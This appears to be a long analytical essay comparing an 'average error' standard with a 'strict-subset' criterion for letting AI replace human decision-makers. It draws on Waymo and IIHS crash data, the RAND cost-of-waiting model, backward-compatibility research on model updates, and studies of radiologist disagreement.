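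The size of the reduction depends on the local human drivers as well as on the machine. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco.

Another difficulty is the age of the cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new vehicles, which have many sensors, are being compared with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, which new human-driven cars also have.

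An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this. NBC Bay Area reports that Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the gap, although two injury claims are too few for a precise figure.

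### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted both clear and doubtful cases and compared the result with police records from the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

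| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% | 11–32% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 15% | 6–40% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 24% | 3–169% |
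| Cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists could be, since they rest on one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Waymo's larger data set suggests a real benefit for both groups, but the company made that comparison with human drivers itself. The institute's study also shows why front-to-rear crashes fell so little. Waymo's cars hit the car in front much less often than human drivers do, but they may be hit from behind no less often.

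Results again varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The study's main weaknesses as an independent check are that judging which crashes people would have reported is subjective, and that the mileage comes from Waymo, because the federal government does not require companies to report it. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

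Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the need for mileage by comparing the proportions of different crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% as large. This fits Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. But these shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes, and its crash types matched the official records only 74% of the time.

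This evidence does not yet support a precise comparison of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the rate in their data, human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance and about six over 271 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but how many fewer is unknown.

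The results also apply only to one company on certain roads. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times the distance in Waymo's data. Some analysts caution that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A car that is safer on those roads may not be safer on an icy country road.

### Harms that the crash rates leave out

The argument depends on the machine's harms being no worse in kind than those it prevents. Waymo's figures are reassuring on severity. Serious crashes have fallen by more than minor ones, so the machine is not preventing many minor crashes while causing a few more deaths.

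But part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their comparison had nobody inside. Jang estimated the effect using crashes severe enough to involve an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

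A defender of the average standard can point out that, per mile driven, an empty car that injures nobody does less harm than an occupied one that injures its driver. But the purpose of a taxi is to carry passengers, and empty miles don't serve it. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for every mile with a passenger. At 32% of the human crash rate, it would have 64% as many crashes per mile with a passenger as a human who drove no empty miles. The reduction in crashes would therefore be 36% instead of 68%. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so the fairest comparison would be with them.

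Crash rates also omit blocked streets and other disruption. Infobae reports that Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A defender of the argument can add these to expected harm, and the machine may well still cause less harm than human drivers. It is harder to know how to weigh a death that a careful person would easily have prevented, or a risk that moves from one group to another. Someone who gives such harms extra weight has rejected the premise that they are no worse in kind, which a lower crash rate cannot establish.

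### The RAND model of the cost of waiting

The best-known defence of the premise about delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. It compares allowing self-driving cars onto American roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the researchers used 500 scenarios that differed in how the cars were introduced, how widely people adopted them and how they improved.

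Allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios in the short term, and in every scenario in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The differences are this large because human driving kills so many people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites a figure of 35,200 deaths in a single year from Mark Rosekind, then the chief American vehicle safety regulator. If every car had been 10% safer, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

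The long-term result depends heavily on how the cars improve. The researchers expected cars already on the road to improve more quickly than cars still in development. For example, suppose human driving kills 36,000 people a year and machines could replace all human drivers at once. If the machines are 10% safer than humans for the first ten years and 90% safer after that, and cars held back from the road would also take ten years to become 90% safer, then starting early saves 36,000 lives during the decade.

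Now suppose that an early crash turns the public against the machines, and the cars stay at 10% safer for 15 years. Companies could instead have waited eight years and released a car that was 90% safer. Over the 15 years, starting early saves 54,000 lives and waiting saves about 227,000. The case for early deployment therefore depends on it not delaying improvement too much.

Teoh and colleagues describe two such setbacks, crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a vehicle from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. But Waymo kept expanding, so one company's failure did not stop the whole industry.

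Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which is some evidence that its cars improved with use. But there were only 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the mix of cities changed, so the fall may not reflect learning.

Waymo's history also suggests a middle course between waiting and full deployment. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Gradual expansion exposes few people while the evidence is weak and still lets engineers learn from real traffic, but it leaves most people facing the risk from human drivers for longer. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, objects in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect machines to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human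 drivers cause.

Kalra and Groves wrote when self-driving cars hardly existed. By Waymo's figures, its robotaxis now pass the 75% threshold for injury crashes on the roads where they run, and the institute's figure of 68% for all police-reportable crashes is not far below it. So few regulators will have to decide whether to admit a robotaxi that is only 10% safer. The question remains open for less developed vehicles, and for AI systems in other fields whose advantage over people is small.

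### More use may mean more harm

A lower rate of harm reduces total harm only if use does not grow too much. If a machine causes a fraction *r* less harm per mile, total harm stays the same when people travel 1/(1 − *r*) times as far. If a car is 10% safer per mile, an 11% rise in travel cancels the benefit. With the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, travel would have to more than triple to cancel it. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

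Cheap robotaxis could increase traffic by attracting people who would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a bus, which is much safer than a car. A robotaxi could therefore be safer than a human-driven car and still raise a former bus passenger's risk. In medicine, too, greater use could outweigh a lower error rate. If a human reader raises false alarms on 10% of 1,000 scans, 100 people face needless further tests. A machine with half that rate would cause 150 false alarms if its low price led doctors to order 3,000 scans.

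A defender can answer that the extra trips and scans have benefits. The German commission hoped that automated cars would give people who cannot drive more freedom to travel, and extra scans may find disease early. These are good reasons to allow the extra trips and scans, but the machine no longer reduces total harm, so its defender has to show that the benefits are worth the additional injuries. A regulator who applies the average standard should therefore say whether the standard limits harm per use or total harm.

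### Incentives to improve beyond the average

The average standard also seems to give a company no reason to keep improving a machine that has passed. A manufacturer that could halve its remaining crashes for a modest sum might prefer to save the money, and people would then die in crashes it could have prevented.

Companies have other reasons to improve. They may have to compensate victims, and passengers will avoid a service they think is dangerous. But these pressures are weaker when victims cannot prove what went wrong or customers cannot compare safety records. To deal with this problem, the German commission's eleventh rule obliges manufacturers and operators to keep improving their systems, including those already in use, where this is technically possible and reasonable. A machine may then start operating once it is better on average, but the separate duty to improve it applies for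 as long as it runs.

Once a better machine exists, the expected-harm argument requires more than beating the human average. Suppose a second machine would make 50 errors in the 10,000 cases instead of 100. Keeping the first would then mean 50 avoidable errors, just as keeping the human meant 400. A regulator who accepts the argument should compare each new machine with the best alternative that people could actually use, which may be another machine. Where the only alternative is a human driver, a machine that is worse than the best one elsewhere may still save lives.

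## The strict-subset criterion defined

The strict-subset criterion compares which cases the machine and the human each get wrong, while the average standard compares only their total errors. A machine that makes far fewer errors than the human still fails the criterion if it gets even one case wrong that the human gets right.

### Two sets of errors

Let M be the set of cases the machine gets wrong and H the set the human gets wrong. The machine meets the strict-subset criterion if M lies inside H and is smaller than H (M ⊊ H). New errors are the cases in M but not in H, removed errors are the cases in H but not in M, and shared errors are the cases in both. To meet the criterion, the machine must make no new errors and remove at least one. If all errors count equally, the machine meets the average standard as long as it removes more errors than it adds.

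Nearly all the difficulty of meeting the criterion lies in making no new errors. The word "strict" only rules out a machine that makes exactly the same errors as the human. If the human again makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, a machine that makes 499 of those errors and no others passes. A machine that makes 100 errors, 99 of which the human also makes, fails because of the one error the human does not make.

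Software researchers use the same relation to compare a new version of a model with the old one. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call an update "globally compatible" if it is right wherever the old version was right. With a human in place of the old version, this is the strict-subset criterion without the requirement that the replacement remove at least one error. Bansal and colleagues call it a "nice ideal" that is difficult to achieve in practice. *MUSCLE* (2024) studies updates to language models and uses the term "instance regression" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a fully compatible update adds no new errors, while a fully incompatible one shares no errors with the old model. All three papers are about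 replacing a model rather than a person.

Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. A high score can be misleading here. The human in the example is right in 9,500 cases. If all of the machine's 100 errors were new, it would still be right in 9,400 of those cases and score 98.9%. (The paper gives a score of 0 for an update whose errors are all new, but under its formula this happens only if the new model is wrong everywhere the old one was right.)

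Listing either set requires agreed correct answers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which doctors have no universally accepted definition or test. A hospital could count how often a machine and a doctor disagree about sepsis, but could not always tell which was wrong.

### How many errors would overlap by chance

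The two error rates in the example, 5% and 1%, are compatible with any of these results:

| Shared errors | New errors | Removed errors | Meets the average standard | Meets the strict-subset criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| 99 | 1 | 401 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 40 | 440 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 95 | 495 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 100 | 500 | Yes | No |

Total errors fall by 400 in every row. If the machine's errors were independent of the human's, each would have a 5% chance of falling on a case the human also gets wrong, so about five of the 100 would be shared and 95 would be new. The chance that all 100 fell inside H would be 0.05 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 10<sup>130</sup>.

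Real errors usually overlap more than this, because some cases are hard for everyone. But even a very large overlap is often not enough to meet the criterion. If each of the machine's errors had a 99% chance of being shared, independently of the others, all 100 would be shared only about 37% of the time. Each error would need a 99.95% chance of being shared for the machine to have a 95% chance of passing.

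The result also depends on the size of the test. With the same 1% error rate and the same 99% chance of sharing each error, the machine would make about ten errors in 1,000 cases and pass about 90% of the time. In 100,000 cases it would make about 1,000 errors and pass about once in 23,000 attempts. The machine would be equally reliable in both tests, but the longer one would give it more opportunities to make a new error.

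We can still calculate a maximum number of new errors from the error rates alone. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) that the rate of new errors cannot exceed the new model's error rate or the old model's accuracy, whichever is lower. In the example, the maximum is 1%, or 100 new errors. A more accurate machine has a lower maximum, but we can rule out new errors from the error rates alone only if the machine makes no errors.

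An improved model can make errors that the earlier version did not. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were better at telling the two outcomes apart in all six comparisons, yet they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the earlier models had got right. Models trained on 200 examples are crude, so much of this loss may be noise, and the results do not apply directly to a comparison between a modern system and a doctor.

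The researchers then added a penalty for new errors to the training. At first this prevented some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further could make the model less accurate overall. A hospital could face the same choice between two machines. Suppose one makes 100 errors, 95 of them new, and the other makes 400, all of which the human also makes. Only the second machine meets the strict-subset criterion, but choosing it means 300 more errors.

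### A win under every weighting

A stronger argument for the criterion comes from disputes about which cases matter most. Each case has a weight of zero or more, which measures how much an error in it counts. The weight may be high because an error would do great harm or because such cases are common. The machine's weighted error is the sum of the weights of the cases it gets wrong, and the human's is the same sum over H.

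M lies inside H exactly when the machine's weighted error is no higher than the human's under every possible weighting:

1. Suppose M lies inside H. Every case that adds to the machine's total then also adds to the human's. Since no weight is negative, the machine's total cannot be higher.
2. Suppose M does not lie inside H, so there is at least one new error. Put all the weight on that case and none on the others. The machine's weighted error is then the whole weight and the human's is zero, so the machine does worse.

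If the machine also avoids an error the human makes, and every case has some weight, it does strictly better than the human. *Utility-Probability Duality*, a work on decision theory, uses a similar definition to compare two utility functions under all probability distributions at once, by checking that one is no higher than the other at any point.

The average standard requires the machine to do better than the human under one weighting of cases, such as equal weights, while the strict-subset criterion requires it to do better under every weighting. A machine that meets the strict-subset criterion therefore stays ahead even if people disagree about which cases matter or some cases become more common. Suppose that, with equal weights, the machine makes 100 errors and the human makes 500. The human also makes five of the machine's errors, but the other 95 are new and all in children's cases.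 If the hospital then takes over a children's ward and such cases become six times as common, the machine makes 575 errors while the human still makes 500. This reversal could not happen if the machine made no new errors.

The guarantee covers only cases like those already compared. Reweighting the 10,000 cases can model a rare disease becoming common, but it cannot show how the machine would handle a disease that was absent from all of them.

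Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, explains why it is difficult to agree on one set of weights. Someone would have to decide whether a pedestrian's death counts two or three times as much as a passenger's, and whether preventing one passenger's death would justify ignoring a number of red lights. He argues that any single weighted figure lets one group's safety concerns override another's. The strict-subset criterion avoids this problem because a machine that meets it does better than the human whatever the weights are. Koopman instead proposes several minimum requirements that a vehicle must meet separately, and he accepts that it need not be perfect.

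A machine can also do better than a human under many weightings of errors but not all. In Feng and colleagues' study of Chinese doctors, the model replaced a doctor if it very probably detected at least as large a share of risks and had no higher a rate of false alarms. Such a model does at least as well however we weigh a missed risk against a false alarm, provided that all missed risks count equally and so do all false alarms. But it may still miss a risky pregnancy that the doctor would have flagged. If the doctor detects 80 of 100 such pregnancies and the model detects 90, the ten that the model misses could all be among the doctor's 80.

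Bertran and colleagues built a training method around the worst possible weighting. It repeatedly shifts weight towards the examples on which the new model does worst compared with the old one, while keeping a minimum weight on every example. On unseen images from three collections, the results were generally similar to those of ordinary training. They concluded that avoiding new errors example by example is hard on fresh data, and that comparing groups of examples may be more suitable in practice.

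### Four readings of the criterion

So far, M and H have been lists of actual decisions. But people make different mistakes on different days, and radiologists differ from one another. "The machine makes no error that the human would have avoided" can therefore mean at least four things:

- Actual decisions: the machine and the human each decide the same cases once, and the machine gets none wrong that the human gets right.
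- Chance of error: in every case the machine is no more likely to be wrong than the human, and in at least one case it is less likely.
- Kinds of error: every kind of mistake that the machine makes is one that humans also make.
- Some competent human: for every case that the machine gets wrong, at least one competent human would get it wrong too.

Suppose 30% of radiologists miss a faint tumour on a chest scan, and a machine that always gives the same answer to the same scan also misses it.

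| Reading | Is the machine's mistake allowed? |
|---|---|
| Actual decisions | Only if the radiologist who read the scan also missed it, a 30% chance |
| Chance of error | No, because the machine's chance of missing it is 100% and the radiologist's is 30% |
| Kinds of error | Yes, if missing a faint tumour counts as one kind of error |
| Some competent human | Yes, if at least one of the radiologists who miss it is competent |

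#### Actual decisions

If the criterion concerns actual decisions, the result depends partly on who was on duty. With five such scans, each read by a different radiologist, the chance that the radiologists would make all five of the AI's mistakes too is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

A human could hardly meet this criterion either. Suppose 1,667 of the 10,000 scans are hard, and a radiologist has a 30% chance of missing the tumour in each of them but reads all the others correctly. She misses about 500. If she forgets the scans and reads them again, and her mistakes are independent of her earlier ones, she again misses about 500, of which about 350 are new. Her second reading therefore fails the criterion when compared with her first. Real radiologists are probably more consistent, but one new miss would be enough to fail.

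#### Chance of error

Comparing chances of error removes the luck of a single reading. The weighting result still holds when the chance of error in each case replaces a right or wrong answer. This comparison also supplies what the argument from prior consent needs. If the machine is no more likely than the human to be wrong in any case, the risk of error gives nobody a reason to refuse the machine, however much she learns about her own case.

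The criterion is severe for a machine that always gives the same answer to the same scan. Its chance of getting a particular scan wrong is either 0% or 100%, so it may fail only on scans that the human always gets wrong. If the human baseline is a radiologist picked at random from the profession, the machine has to find every tumour that at least one radiologist would sometimes find.

Comparing the chance of error on each case can favour a machine that makes more errors on average. Suppose 30% of radiologists miss the tumour on each of ten scans, so that a randomly chosen radiologist misses three on average. A machine that always misses the same tumour and finds the other nine fails the criterion, because its chance of error on that scan is 100%. A machine that misses each tumour at random 20% of the time passes, although it misses two on average. A hospital that cares about the number of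 missed tumours would prefer the first machine.

One response is to compare error rates across groups of similar scans instead of single scans, which leads towards the group-wise standard. The machine that misses one of the ten would then have an error rate of 10%, compared with the radiologists' 30%.

#### Kinds of error

Mistakes that no human would make are a practical concern because existing safeguards may not catch them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that society has built its safeguards around the mistakes people commonly make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one.

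An experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows how changing which errors an AI makes can do harm even if it makes fewer. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, so they had reason to learn which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but worse than with the old AI if it did, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. A surgeon who has learned what the local radiologist tends to miss could have the same trouble if an AI replaces the radiologist.

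A rule about kinds of error depends on how narrowly we define each kind. "Missing a tumour" is a mistake that radiologists make, but "missing a large tumour in the middle of a clear lung" may not be. The rule also sets no limit on frequency, so a machine that missed 2,000 faint tumours would pass if radiologists sometimes miss a faint tumour.

An unfamiliar mistake is also not necessarily worse than a familiar one. IEEE Spectrum's *Cars May Think But Will They Achieve Artificial Stupidity* recalls that chess masters used to sneer at "typical computer mistakes". In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon remarked that if machines could criticise people, they would start with "typical human mistakes".

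#### Some competent human

Whether some competent human would make the same mistake depends on how many humans we ask. Suppose each competent radiologist has a 1% chance of missing a fairly obvious tumour. The chance that at least one misses it is about 10% among ten radiologists and over 99% among 500. In a large enough profession, this test would allow almost any mistake.

A machine could even pass this test while doing worse than every radiologist. If ten competent radiologists each miss a different 100 scans, a machine that misses all 1,000 makes only mistakes that some competent human would also have made. Limiting the kinds of error a machine may make has the same weakness. Neither reading guarantees that the machine meets even the average standard, whereas the readings about actual decisions and chances of error do.

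Koopman wants an automated vehicle to avoid every reasonably avoidable crash. When it does crash, it should at least have tried to avoid the crash as well as a skilled, defensive human driver would have. This benchmark is much stricter than one that excuses a crash whenever the manufacturer can find one competent, licensed driver who would have reacted too late to avoid it.

### Why a human check would add nothing

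If the machine meets the strict-subset criterion for actual decisions, it harms nobody through a wrong decision that the human would have got right. Having the human check its yes-or-no decisions also can't improve them. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and it is always the machine, because the machine is never wrong where the human is right. In the example with 100 shared errors, they disagree in 400 cases, and a human who overrode the machine would be wrong in all 400. In the other 9,600 cases they agree, so a check changes nothing.

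*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the most a check could achieve. Let Ω be the rate of new errors, meaning the share of cases in which the human is right and the machine is wrong. Let R be the rate of removed errors, meaning the share in which the machine is right and the human is wrong. A perfect referee, who picks the correct answer whenever either the human or the machine has it, improves on the better of the two by the smaller of Ω and R. If there are no new errors, Ω is zero and even a perfect referee does no better than the machine alone.

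If the errors are independent, the human can correct some of the machine's errors. The two disagree in 590 cases, and the human is right in 95 of them. A referee who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would cut the machine's errors from 100 to five. A human who overrode the machine whenever they disagreed would raise them to 500.

Most human checks fall far short of a perfect referee, who would pick the right answer whenever either the human or the machine had it. Shi and colleagues tested groups of three people and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. The groups were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect referee would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried many automatic ways of choosing between the human and machine answers, but even the best were on average 0.3 percentage points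 less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

There is evidence that people can sometimes recognise a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call screeners at a child maltreatment hotline who saw a risk score from an algorithm. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown misestimated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Full automation would have removed that protection. But the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) warns that for some decisions, letting humans override a machine will lead to more errors. Whether overrides reduce errors depends on how many new errors the machine makes and how well people spot them.

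Even when a machine meets the criterion, the argument rules out a human reviewer only if she repeats the decision she would have made alone. A more skilled colleague may catch an error that she and the machine both made, and so may she if she has more time or can see the machine's reasoning. Occasional checks could also reveal new errors that the machine has begun to make after an update.

### Shared errors and Pareto improvements

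Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Replacing the human with a machine that meets the strict-subset criterion looks like a Pareto improvement. If each case concerns one person and a wrong decision harms that person, removing 400 errors and adding none benefits 400 people and harms no one.

A machine that only meets the average standard may leave some people worse off. If it removes 495 errors and introduces 95 new ones, 495 people gain and 95 lose. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. If every error costs its victim $1,000, the winners gain $495,000 and could repay the losers' $95,000 with $400,000 left over. The 95 remain worse off unless there is a scheme for paying them.

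Meeting the strict-subset criterion does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, because some people benefit from errors. Suppose an official would award a benefit to someone who does not qualify, and a machine correctly refuses it. The machine has removed an error, but the claimant has lost money. A dangerous defendant whom a judge would have released is also worse off if a machine correctly keeps him in jail. The criterion protects people from new wrong decisions, but not from losses caused by correct ones. A full count of the people made worse off would also include the staff who lose their jobs.

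Another difficulty is that errors come in degrees. Suppose a nurse and a machine both get the dose of a drug wrong for the same patient, but the nurse gives twice the right amount and the machine gives ten times as much. This is a shared error, so the machine can still meet the criterion if the patient would survive the nurse's mistake but die from the machine's. The same problem arises when there are more than two possible answers, because two wrong diagnoses of the same patient can do very different amounts of harm. A human check could then be useful even though it would not reduce the number of errors.

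To close this gap, a regulator could require the machine to cause no more harm than the human in any case, and less in at least one. This works for errors of any size. The weighting result still holds, because if the machine does more harm in even one case, some weighting of the cases makes it worse overall. But the requirement is even harder to meet, since the machine must also do no more harm than the human in cases where both err.

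Economists have faced a similar choice between one fixed weighting and all possible weightings. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that earlier work had assumed we can compare different people's welfare either fully or not at all. Full comparison lets us add up gains and losses, whereas with no comparison we can approve a change only if nobody loses. Sen developed a range of assumptions between the two.

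*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) explains that Sen allowed a limited set of weights on people's welfare instead of fixing one. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can say no without knowing exactly how much each Roman's welfare should count.

The same approach applies to errors. Suppose everyone agrees that no case matters more than five times as much as any other. The machine with 95 new errors and 495 removed ones then does better than the human under every weighting anyone would accept, because even if each new error counts five times as much as each removed one, the new errors add up to 475, less than 495. If some people think one case could matter six times as much as another, the new errors could add up to 570, and the machine would no longer pass. With no limit on how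 much more one case can matter than another, a single new error is enough to fail the machine, and the test becomes the strict-subset criterion.

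## How far machine errors overlap with human errors

Most of the evidence comes from medical images and from standard tests of image recognition and language, where humans and machines can be given the same cases. The strict-subset criterion requires this case-by-case comparison, which is rarely possible in road traffic because no human driver meets exactly the situation that a robotaxi has just met (engineers sometimes use a simulated driver instead). Some of the evidence is about replacing one doctor with another, and it shows how demanding the criterion would be for people.

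### Radiologists compared with each other

The radiologist Henry Garland drew attention to disagreement among X-ray readers in 1949. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports figures from that year in which readers disagreed with each other about 10 to 20% of chest X-rays from people with suspected tuberculosis. Fifty years later, a study of emergency X-rays found major disagreements between two readers in 5 to 9% of cases.

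If two readers have the same error rate, each is wrong in about half of their disagreements on a yes-or-no question. Replacing one emergency reader with the other would then add errors on 2.5 to 4.5% of X-rays and remove errors on as many others.

Radiologists also disagree with themselves. Brady describes a 2010 experiment in which three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. They differed substantially from a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. The sample is too small to show that radiologists agree less with themselves than with colleagues.

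In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, readers examined X-rays of children who lived with a tuberculosis patient. Pairs of readers agreed on 90 to 93% of the images, and individual readers agreed with their own earlier reading on 84 to 95.5%. Even a reader who agreed with herself on 95.5% of images would change her answer on 450 of 10,000 X-rays. If her two readings were equally accurate, about 225 of those changes would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

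Finer judgements are less stable. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, a radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and chose the same severity class both times for 69% of them. For nearly all the others, the two grades differed by one class.

High agreement is also easier to reach when most images are normal. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Radiologists judging 1,100 chest X-rays reached 0.51 for fractures but only 0.18 for nodules, the small spots that can be early lung cancer.

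Most disagreements do little harm. In *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, emergency physicians' readings of 16,111 X-rays conflicted with another reading in 1,044 cases, or 6.5%. About three-quarters of these conflicts needed no action. About 20 were major, meaning the patient had to come back or was at serious risk.

If we compare actual decisions, a radiologist who replaces another would therefore fail the strict-subset criterion, and so would the same radiologist on another day. If we compare chances of error, a radiologist whose skill has not changed is equally likely to be wrong on both days, so she fails only because the criterion also requires her to remove some errors. A colleague would still fail if he were weaker on even one type of scan. Hospitals let doctors take over from each other every day, so a useful benchmark for a machine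 is the number of new errors that another qualified doctor would add.

### Negative flips between versions of a model

Software developers face the same problem when they replace a model with a newer version. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the cases that only the new model gets wrong "negative flips". The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips.

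The researchers compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting points. Each was right on 78.3% of the ImageNet test images, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. If each copy was wrong on half of those images, replacing one with the other adds new errors on 5.2% of all test images without changing the error rate.

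Upgrades to better networks also added new errors. In the table, the last two columns follow from the published rates.

| Change of model | Old error rate | New error rate | New errors, share of all images | Removed errors, share of all images | Share of the new model's errors that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a second ResNet-18 | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 21% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 19% |
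| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% | 18% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, trained to imitate the old model | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% | 11% |
| 16 ResNet-18s to 16 ResNet-50s | 26.07% | 22.20% | 1.64% | 5.51% | 7% |

The ordinary upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 removes 928 errors in 10,000 images and adds 489. Yan and colleagues reduced the number of new errors by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. This slightly reduced accuracy. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked better, but it takes 16 times as much computing.

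Neither method eliminated new errors. Imitating a doctor this way would also be harder than imitating a network, because a developer can run the old network on every training image, while a hospital usually has only one or two readings of each scan.

Updates to language models show the same pattern. *MUSCLE* reports negative flip rates above 60% in some cases, with more flips when the update improved performance less. Flips were common in dialogue summarisation because the scores are continuous, so even a slightly worse summary can count as a flip.

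Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models. Six updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points, with the largest gain from Llama 2 to Llama 3. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted. Each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. On a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

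The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so these rates may not apply to the best models of 2026. But the results show that even a gain of 20 points does not rule out new errors.

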